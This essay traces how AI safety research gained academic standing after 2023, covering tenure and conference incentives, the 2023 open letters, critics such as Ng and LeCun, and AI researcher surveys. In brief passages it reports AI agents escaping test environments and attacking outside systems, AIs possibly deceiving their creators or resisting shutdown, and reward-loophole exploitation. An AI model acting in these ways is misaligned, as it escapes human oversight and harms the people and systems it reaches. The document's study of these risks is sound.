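# How the academic standing of AI safety research changed after 2023

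## How academic standing works, and where AI safety stood before 2023

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones. Some of it concerns extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Through most of the 2010s, academics in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) had little regard for this subject, and some feared that working on it would harm their careers. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to found modern machine learning, and hundreds of others publicly warned of extinction risk, and governments began to take an interest.

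A research area's standing is how highly academics regard it. It shows in which papers conferences accept, which projects funders give grants to, and which researchers universities hire and tenure. How far AI safety's standing rose after 2023, and whether the warnings raised it, depends a good deal on how high it was before.

### Safety, alignment and ethics

Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It concerns a system's aims, not its abilities. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that an AI can fail at a task only because it does not know how to do it, which is not a failure of alignment.

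AI ethics research studies harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It has its own conferences and history, and much of its past work studied systems already in use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. It found that ethics researchers had mostly tackled injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency and weak governance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one field, so any respect ethics researchers had earned probably did little for the standing of safety researchers.

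AI safety was a tiny field in 2020 and 2021, though estimates of its size depend on what counts as safety research. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. By that definition, safety made up 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020. Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, went through the 2021 papers of one large conference, NeurIPS, by hand and put the safety-related share at about 2%. He treats robustness as a safety problem, which probably explains much of the gap, though the year and the set of conferences also differ.

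### What a machine-learning career depends on

A new professor at an American research university usually starts on the tenure track, a probation of about six years. The university then either grants tenure, a permanent post that it can take away only for grave cause, or ends the appointment. Rules differ in other countries, but most put young academics through a similar probation. Austin Henley, who held a tenure-track post before moving to industry, recalls "supreme freedom" over what to work on, as long as the work met the requirements for funding, publications and service.

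In machine learning, conference papers count for much more than journal articles. Researchers send their best work to a few large annual meetings, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where anonymous reviewers reject most submissions. Reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. When decisions depend so much on taste, a reviewer's feeling that a topic is unserious can easily get a paper rejected.

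Academic standing also depends on citations, the number of later papers that refer to one's own. Citations are very unevenly distributed. According to Hendrycks's analysis, the top 1% of researchers who led a paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020 received 35.5% of the citations to such papers. Researchers in a small area are at a disadvantage because citations come mostly from people working on related topics, and there are few of them.

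Grants pay for students, and students run most of the experiments. In 2022 Hendrycks estimated that a typical computer-science grant from the US National Science Foundation was roughly $500,000 and that a doctoral student cost about $100,000 a year, so one grant pays for about one student's doctorate. Other academics review the grant applications. Students consider the job market when they choose supervisors. Hendrycks estimated that the median student at a top department leads two papers at the top conferences before graduating, while a student who becomes a professor at a top university usually has at least eight. A student who wants such a post cannot spend many years on papers that reviewers dislike. A professor who works on a topic that other academics distrust may therefore attract fewer students, publish less, and have a weaker case for the next grant.

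In a tenure review, the department writes to senior professors elsewhere, often about ten, and asks them in confidence how the candidate compares with others at the same stage and whether the work matters. Suppose that one senior researcher in ten thinks a topic is frivolous. If the department picked ten referees at random, the chance of reaching at least one such sceptic would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If three in ten thought so, it would be 97%. Departments do not pick at random, and candidates can often suggest names, so the real chance is lower. Still, a minority who dismiss a topic can harm a candidate's career even when most of the field is indifferent to it.

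A tenured professor who takes up an unfashionable topic attracts less grant money and fewer applicants, but keeps the job and can wait for opinion to change. An untenured professor with a six-year probation uses up a third of it by spending two years on work that nobody cites, and a change of opinion in year eight comes too late for someone who had to leave in year six. Doctoral students have even less freedom because they first need their supervisor's approval.

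Safety researchers were also at a disadvantage because almost no university departments existed to hire them specifically for safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls AI safety a discipline but acknowledges that some readers reserve that word for communities with their own departments. A safety researcher who wanted a professorship in computer science had to persuade faculty who mostly worked on other subjects.

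A faculty job had advantages for those who could get one. Krueger accepted a tenure-track job at Cambridge in 2021 and explained why in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The reasons were that a faculty job at a top university carries more status than a research job in a company, that tenure protects its holder better than any technology firm does, and that firms do not support many kinds of outspoken advocacy. Krueger also guessed that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry.

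### From mockery to polite disregard

Krueger has also given the fullest account of how the field treated extinction risk before 2023. He was already worried about it when he arrived in Montreal in 2013 to study under Bengio, and he hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry. Instead, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee, he found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said that for most of his time in the field the subject was "taboo", and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it".

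His recollections of those first years are more mixed than that testimony. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were mad. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people would probably wipe them out. The book attracted press coverage, and Bengio went on Canadian radio to play the idea down, then sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger remembers plenty of open mockery from others at this time, but his famous supervisor was willing to argue with a master's student about the subject and did not treat it as taboo.

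Many researchers could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, and others who raised the alarm, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked outside universities. Neither objection applied to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, who spoke about the danger on a panel at an AI conference in 2013. But Krueger says people in his own part of the field wrote Russell off as a researcher in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the older methods, largely logic and hand-written rules, that machine learning had displaced. The most influential researchers in deep learning, the many-layered neural networks then taking over the field, were Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Krueger remembers all three as dismissive. Andrew Ng, another leading figure in deep learning, compared concern about the danger to worrying about overpopulation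 on Mars.

Shortly before the warning of May 2023, Krueger (2023) argued in *Facing AI extinction* that researchers were so sure mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks and regarded the outsiders who still asked as ignorant readers of science fiction. Hendrycks gives much the same history: after enthusiasm and money dried up in the "AI winters", talk of human-level AI sounded to colleagues like talk of nuclear fusion, which was always being promised.

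Hendrycks and Krueger both give reasons to think safety researchers were partly responsible for their low standing. Safety researchers had published little that a machine-learning academic would recognise as good work. Hendrycks thought that they complained a lot relative to what they contributed, and that this made them unpopular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Krueger to similar effect. Many alignment researchers posted their work on a web forum whose members had endorsed unsupported claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and established academics who read these posts concluded that the writers were confident and knew nothing. Krueger also listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not submitting to the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers,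 and they were too busy. Work that was never submitted could earn them little credit with hiring committees. Their low standing came partly from prejudice and partly from their own choices, but the surviving accounts do not show how much each contributed.

AI safety first gained some academic standing in 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop under that name. The paper turned the worry into questions that a student could study with experiments, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way, or from exploiting a loophole in the score used to reward it. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger describes the term "AI safety", which came into use around 2015, as an effort to make work on extinction risk legitimate by widening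 it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

This made other researchers more polite. Krueger recalls telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and hearing that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision. Bengio, who had called the concern nonsense, came to accept that a few people should probably study it, though he thought other problems were more pressing. Other colleagues now complained that talk of extinction was a distraction, and Krueger dates the start of the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers to this period.

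It also meant keeping quiet about the original motive. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research programme under four headings: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing the dangers of deploying them. Its abstract appeals to the growing use of machine learning where the stakes are high. Hendrycks later explained that the paper addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and he covered much of the same material again for readers who would be. By then a young researcher could build a career on robustness or monitoring, but it was less clear whether they could safely say that the purpose was to prevent extinction.

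### The evidence from 2022, and who gave it

Hendrycks described the field in 2022 as one where "safety" and "value alignment" were toxic words, although "safety" was recovering through its association with respectable topics like robustness and uncertainty. He wrote that colleagues derided talk of superintelligence as unserious, and that people in companies could mention human-level AI more freely than people in universities. He based this mainly on his own experience, and surveys from the period suggest somewhat more sympathy than he reported.

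In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 (Gates, 2022). Gates wrote to them without an introduction and left the risks of advanced AI out of the invitation, so as not to attract only people who were already worried. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, and not all of those could have defined it. When Gates presented the arguments for concern, many agreed that a very capable system might fail to do exactly what its designers intended. Fewer accepted that it would have an incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Some answered that designers would not build systems that way, or that people could physically stop the machine, and some thought that human-level AI would never come. Many were tired of comparisons with the *Terminator*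 films.

The interviewees sound more unfamiliar with the subject than hostile to it, which fits Krueger's first impression of Montreal better than it fits the word "taboo". Most had not thought about AI fifty years ahead, and Gates remarks that nothing in their work rewards them for doing so. The interviews do not settle how taking the subject seriously affected careers, though. Gates's core questions covered the arguments but not what colleagues would say to someone who believed them, and most of the interviewees were senior doctoral students, who can report little about what happens in a tenure committee.

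Nearly all of this testimony comes from people in the safety community. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published it, and Gates was arguing for more work on the problem. People who believe they were right early have good reason to remember the scorn vividly. Krueger's testimony to the committee names no one who lost a post or was refused tenure over the subject, and fear of career damage is weaker evidence than an actual case. Fear is still enough to keep people away, though, and there is no record of those who stayed away.

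Some support comes from outside the safety field. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, told the magazine Transformer that academics felt the kind of suspicion people have of someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer's main funder also pays for a good deal of safety work, but Saphra's description does not flatter the field. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagreed with them about the danger, is a better witness because he had no interest in making safety researchers look persecuted. In May 2023, according to International Business Times' *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity*, he wrote that AI researchers' most common reaction to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". The scorn was therefore real, and some of it lasted into 2023. Damage to careers is plausible, given how tenure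 works, but these accounts do not document it.

### The thaw before the warnings

By then the practical usefulness of alignment methods had already begun to shift attitudes, and concern about extinction had little to do with the change. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. It could translate, but it did not reliably follow a request to translate. A user had to write out a pattern, such as "strawberry" and "orange" each followed by its French equivalent, and then leave a gap after "apple" for the model to fill. Alignment researchers had for years drawn more or less this distinction between having an ability and being disposed to use it on request. Alignment methods turned such models into products that anyone could use. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* Krueger says that the problem went from "dismissed as nonsense"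 to central "almost overnight".

Krueger attributes the field's new interest mainly to this commercial usefulness, and little of it to curiosity or worry about extinction. His recollections suggest that students became interested sooner than many professors. At every conference he attended in this period, he recalls, about half a dozen people told him that students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. This is the best evidence in his account of how a low reputation holds a field back, because a supervisor who thinks a topic is worthless can stop the work before any reviewer sees it.

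According to Krueger, what professors said in private changed next. From 2021, and more strongly in 2022, researchers who had been in the field at least as long as he had came to him seriously worried about human extinction and asked what they should do. If he is right, part of the shift in opinion came before the public warnings and was not caused by them. His account deserves some caution because worried professors would naturally seek him out, so he met more of them than a random colleague would have. Around 2015 he had also told his laboratory, years too early, that the study of these risks was fast becoming a reputable scientific field. And when Gates asked in early 2022, most of the authors interviewed had not heard the term "alignment". The shift was probably well under way among people who worked with large language models but barely noticeable elsewhere.

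Cambridge's hiring of Krueger in 2021 is stronger evidence, though only a single case. He had argued openly about extinction risk for years and still got a tenure-track post. Many researchers now worked on alignment, but they usually treated it as an engineering problem that posed no existential threat. Krueger recalls that those who did see such a threat still tended to drop hints first and watch how the other person reacted. When the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, the preamble gave the difficulty of voicing such concerns as a reason for the statement.

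## The warnings of 2023 and how endorsement can change a field's standing

The Center for AI Safety's statement came at the end of about nine weeks of public warnings. They began on 29 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It also called for public funding of technical AI safety research, which would have helped academics in the field directly.

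The Future of Life Institute's letter had over 1,100 signatures on the first day, according to Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and 27,565 by 5 May. Anyone could sign on the institute's website, so the total is weak evidence of what academics thought, and the individual names are more informative. Russell signed, as expected, but so did Bengio, who had played down the danger for years. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes Bengio saying a week later that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Hinton and many people at the leading AI companies did not sign.

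The letter did not immediately make the subject respectable. In April, Krueger described a White House briefing at which the press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, announced that he was leaving Google, where he had worked since it bought his start-up for $44 million in 2013. According to Fortune (2023), he said he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. In a post that day, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and denied that he had left to criticise the company.

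### Why Bengio changed his mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio described at length how his view had changed. He had known the arguments for years and had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which explains how people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He followed the reasoning but didn't feel that it applied to his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like much of a threat.

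When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, although OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training or better data. Bengio had spent over two years on a new training method meant to supply the deliberate reasoning he thought such models lacked. If the gap was already narrowing without his method, human-level AI might be close. He cut his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

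He took another argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Digital machines can share what they learn far faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. A system that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore soon surpass it.

The arguments had hardly changed since 2019, and Bengio endorsed them largely because of advances in language models. This makes it harder to credit the warnings with what happened next. Bengio (2026), in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, later criticized himself more harshly, writing that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe in order to continue the work he loved. Many of his colleagues had the same motive, so better arguments alone would probably not have moved them either.

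### One sentence and 350 names

The statement Krueger initiated came out on 30 May 2023. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), more than 350 people had signed by the time of release. More than 100 of them were professors of AI. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is much better evidence about academics than the pause letter's total.

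The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stressed how eminent the signatories were. Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists. Other signatories had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Machine-learning academics who had dismissed Bostrom and Russell could hardly say that Hinton and Bengio did not understand neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Nobody from Meta's leadership did, and LeCun, who led its AI research, had not signed by the day of release.

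The Center for AI Safety's list also includes several assistant professors, such as Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton and Diyi Yang of Stanford. Assistant professors in the United States usually don't have tenure yet. A hundred professors is still a small part of a field whose largest conference draws more than ten thousand people, and most of the field took no public position.

Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. They did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". As a result, signing it committed people to very little. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it does not endorse existing safety research, so a professor could sign it and still reject most of the safety papers they reviewed.

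Another aim, according to the preamble, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two professors both worry about extinction, but each expects the other to laugh, so neither mentions it. If a friend privately tells each about the other, each learns that the other is worried, but not that the other knows the same about them, and they may still keep quiet. A published list solves this problem because each can see the names and knows that the other can too.

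Hendrycks believed the field was in roughly this position. He told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people voiced concern in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. His account fits Krueger's memory of worried colleagues who dropped hints and watched for a reaction, though Krueger and Hendrycks had more reason than anyone to see the field this way.

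### How endorsement could raise standing

Most reviewers and hiring committees knew little about AI safety in 2023. People who have to judge an unfamiliar topic quickly often ask who else takes it seriously. Before that spring, the best-known people who did were a philosopher, some members of a web forum, and Russell. Afterwards they included Hinton and Bengio. Their support mattered if it led a reviewer to judge a paper on its methods instead of rejecting it for its topic, even if the reviewer was still not worried about extinction.

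The endorsements could also restrain people who still thought the topic foolish. In 2019 a referee could mock it in a tenure letter without risk. By late 2023 the same letter would have implied that two winners of the field's highest prize were foolish too, and some referees would presumably have softened their criticism or said nothing. In a forum discussion titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one writer openly defends using Hinton's name this way. The writer calls him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admits that the argument is not very rational, but thinks that dismissing an idea because it has low status is even less rational.

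For researchers without tenure, the main effect would be to make speaking out less risky. The first person in a department to raise an unpopular worry takes far more risk than the tenth. The organisers avoided this problem by showing the text to a few eminent people first, including Hinton, and then publishing all the names together, so that no assistant professor had to go first.

Extending the calculation about tenure referees to conference papers suggests that a moderate change of opinion would help papers much more than tenure cases, so papers should benefit first. Suppose that endorsement cuts the share of senior researchers who think the topic frivolous from 30% to 10%. For a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers, the chance of getting at least one sceptic falls from 66% to 27%. For a tenure case with ten letters, it falls only from 97% to 65%. One hostile report does not always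 lead to rejection, but the pattern should hold in a weaker form.

If the warnings did raise the field's standing, several things should have followed:

- More researchers should tell surveys that safety matters.
- The main conferences should accept more safety papers, and a larger share of those submitted.
- Applicants should find grants easier to get.
- Universities should create posts for safety researchers and give some of them tenure.
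- Established researchers should change topic.

The last of these is the most demanding, because researchers who change topics give up years of expertise, whereas signing a one-sentence statement takes a minute. Hinton himself does not meet it. According to a recollection in the same forum discussion, he said that he wanted to retire and did outreach, and had no plans to do safety research.

Some evidence also counts against the mechanism. The Asilomar Principles, AI guidelines that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, already had the support of laboratory heads and well-known researchers. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that even LeCun agreed to them. Yet five years later Hendrycks still found "safety" a toxic word among academics. Either broad principles were too mild to change anyone's view of the subject, or endorsement has less effect than its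 organisers hope.

### Other explanations

At least three other things could have raised the field's standing in the same years. ChatGPT let every academic judge a capable language model's abilities and failures without relying on anyone's testimony. New funding attracts researchers whatever they think of the danger. Alignment methods had also become commercially valuable, so a student could now work on alignment solely for the job prospects. The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

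Each explanation leads one to expect a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | When standing should start to rise | What should gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | After spring 2023 | Work that openly concerns extinction or loss of control |
| Public language models | From the end of 2022 | Any research on language models, including their present harms |
| New money | When grants and fellowships arrive | Topics that funders name |
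| Commercial value | Before 2023 | Methods that improve products |

Conference deadlines give a little evidence about whether the warnings led to new research. Submissions to NeurIPS 2023 were due in mid-May, two weeks before the statement, and reviewers read them over the summer. The statement might have made those reviewers more favorable, but it cannot have prompted the papers. The pause letter probably didn't prompt them either, since it came only seven weeks before the deadline and most projects take longer than that.

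Timing cannot fully separate the explanations, because one partly caused another. ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, and his signature may then have changed other people's. The warnings' own effect is only what they added to the effect the models would have had anyway. One signatory, commenting later on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, credited ChatGPT with making it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and the statement with making it acceptable to say that AI could cause extinction. This is plausible, but the signatory's evidence comes from showing the list of names to charities, business leaders and officials, who do not decide academic tenure.

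### The objections

Andrew Ng's first response is a small piece of evidence that endorsement worked. In June 2023 he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, a subject he had once compared to overpopulation on Mars. He recognised other risks, such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, and he compared the alarm with old panics about lifts and cars. But he also felt obliged to keep an open mind because he had high regard for some of the people who disagreed, and he planned to consult people who might explain the danger to him.

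In the same letter, Ng passed on a remark by Chris Manning, a Stanford professor of language processing, that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and do not share the views of a loud safety crowd. Hendrycks had said that many people were quietly worried. Both claimed the support of people who had not spoken, and finding out which of them was right would take a survey with a proper sample rather than a list of volunteers.

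By October Ng had become more hostile. He told the *Australian Financial Review*, according to Business Insider, that the largest technology companies hoped to bring about strict regulation by spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he argued that a licence requirement would crush innovation and that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. His suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the US Senate in May that governments should regulate advanced AI, and he supported a licence for the makers of the largest models. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported the objection that such a system could give a few companies a near-monopoly.

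Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely, which, as Business Insider quotes him, "does not fit this conspiracy theory". This is a good defence of himself and of most of the professors, who had nothing to gain from licences. The statement did not mention licences either. But Hinton's reply does not clear the company heads, who gave up nothing by signing. It also does not explain why people who feared the technology so much continued to release and improve it, a question Goudarzi (2023) raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

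LeCun's version of the charge is harder to rebut because it could be true even if every signatory was sincere. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. LeCun had an interest too, as he worked for Meta, which released its models openly. His charge concerns the effect of the warnings on regulation, which is a separate question from whether extinction is a real risk or whether the research is good.

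The companies' signatures could have raised or lowered the field's academic standing. They gave sceptical professors evidence that the people who knew the newest systems best were worried. But they also made it easy to regard the warnings as publicity, and a professor who did so might think less of safety research than before.

Other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to draw attention away from data theft, bias, energy use and the pollution of public information. The Center for AI Safety's press release had said it was crucial to address present harms, and Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, pointed to his earlier concern with discrimination and concentrated power. The pause letter even cited a paper Bender had co-written. But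 acknowledging present harms would not satisfy critics who objected to where the attention went. IT Brew cites an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, which found that news coverage gave existential risk disproportionate attention. This is fair evidence about news coverage, but it does not show that ethics researchers lost papers, grants or posts, which would be the relevant loss in a university.

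People still make this complaint. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a journalist's objection that Bengio spoke of AIs that might one day deceive their creators but did not mention the fake videos already affecting public debate. It also reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave AI researchers a keynote titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

### Later endorsements, and where the two men stand in 2026

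In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their work on neural networks. He expected the prize to help his warnings about AI. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*. The University of Toronto's *In his words* summarised a news conference at which he urged many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety and said he wanted governments to make large companies provide the computing power. The prize probably influenced politicians and university presidents more than reviewers at NeurIPS, because it was not for safety research and machine-learning academics already knew who Hinton was.

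In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that went much further than the one-sentence warning of 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio both signed, and the institute has since collected 134,015 signatures. Researchers who sign it take a much more definite position than those who signed in 2023, but a petition signed by so many members of the public is poor evidence of academic opinion.

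The warnings of 2026 concern things that have already happened. AI agents built by leading companies broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems, and Bengio addressed the UN Security Council about it on 23 September. On 13 October, he and Hinton joined around 400 scientists from 34 countries in asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. LeCun did not sign. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he attributes the incidents mainly to poor engineering and not to any existential risk. The three men, who shared the Turing Award, are still divided as they were in May 2023. The incidents also make it harder to trace the causes of the field's standing, since they could have changed academics' minds in 2026 even if no letter had been published.

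Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that this was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right in that no tested model produces the figure. Bengio had acknowledged in 2023 that there was no past experience of more intelligent machines from which to draw statistics, but he argued that people had to take precautions anyway. Hinton, who wants to slow AI development, said in November that people could still do much to prevent extinction but were putting in far too little effort (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence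 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Bengio also wants to slow down, and he now asks other researchers to do more than sign statements. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI. In an October 2026 essay addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he accepted that there were real reasons to stay at the leading AI companies, but told those who put safety first that it was time to leave.

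## What AI researchers said about safety before and after 2023

Two large surveys of AI researchers, one conducted before the 2023 warnings and one after, can show whether more researchers came to think that safety matters. Both belong to a series run by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that writes about the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the two surveys together.

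The first survey ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. The second ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, more than four months after the statement on extinction risk. The team wrote to every author it could reach from six outlets: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a machine-learning journal. It got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the number who answered any one question was much smaller.

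### Most of the rise came before 2022

In one question, the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. It defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples were making models easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research. The team had asked the same question in a smaller survey in 2016.

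| Year | Answered this question | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

If the respondents were random samples, the change from 2022 to 2023 would have a margin of error of about six points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. The 19-point rise from 2016 to 2022 is well outside its margin of about nine points. Most of the shift in opinion therefore came before both ChatGPT and the warnings.

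The wider sample in 2023 complicates the comparison. About 58% of the people who opened that survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the rest had published only in the four new outlets. If the newcomers cared less about safety, their answers could have hidden a rise among the original group. For example, support among NeurIPS and ICML authors could have climbed from 68% to 75%, and the overall figure would still be 70% if 63% of the newcomers agreed. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups had similar opinions, but their detailed published comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the safety question. A gap of 12 points between authors at such similar conferences would be surprising, so a large hidden rise is unlikely, though a rise of a few points is quite possible.

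The question also asked respondents to compare what they wanted with the present, and governments and companies paid much more attention to safety in late 2023 than in mid-2022. Someone who answered "more" in both years may have wanted a good deal more in 2023 than in 2022. Support could therefore have grown somewhat while the figure stayed flat, though the figure doesn't measure by how much.

The survey could detect changes in opinion. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Fourteen months later that date had moved to 2047. Bengio had become more worried when he came to expect human-level AI sooner, but the respondents as a group did not become more worried when their forecast moved earlier.

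Their estimates of extinction risk hardly moved. The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports how likely researchers thought it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in both years, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. If the warnings led many researchers to raise their estimates of extinction risk, about as many others must have lowered theirs.

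### Hendrycks's quiet worriers and Manning's quiet majority

The surveys give some support to both Hendrycks's claim that many researchers were privately worried and Manning's claim that most did not share the safety researchers' views.

Sympathy for safety concerns was common before anyone signed the statement, as Hendrycks said. In 2022, about two thirds of survey respondents wanted more safety research. In 2023, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, so concern extended well beyond "a handful of doomers".

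But Manning could point to other answers in the same surveys. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and in 2023, 55% did. They may have been thinking of the general public rather than Hinton, so their answers are not a direct judgement on safety researchers, but they do suggest that most respondents distrusted much of the alarm they heard.

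The team also summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Reviewers and hiring committees also have to compare topics, so a researcher could regard alignment as important and still prefer to hire someone who works on computer vision.

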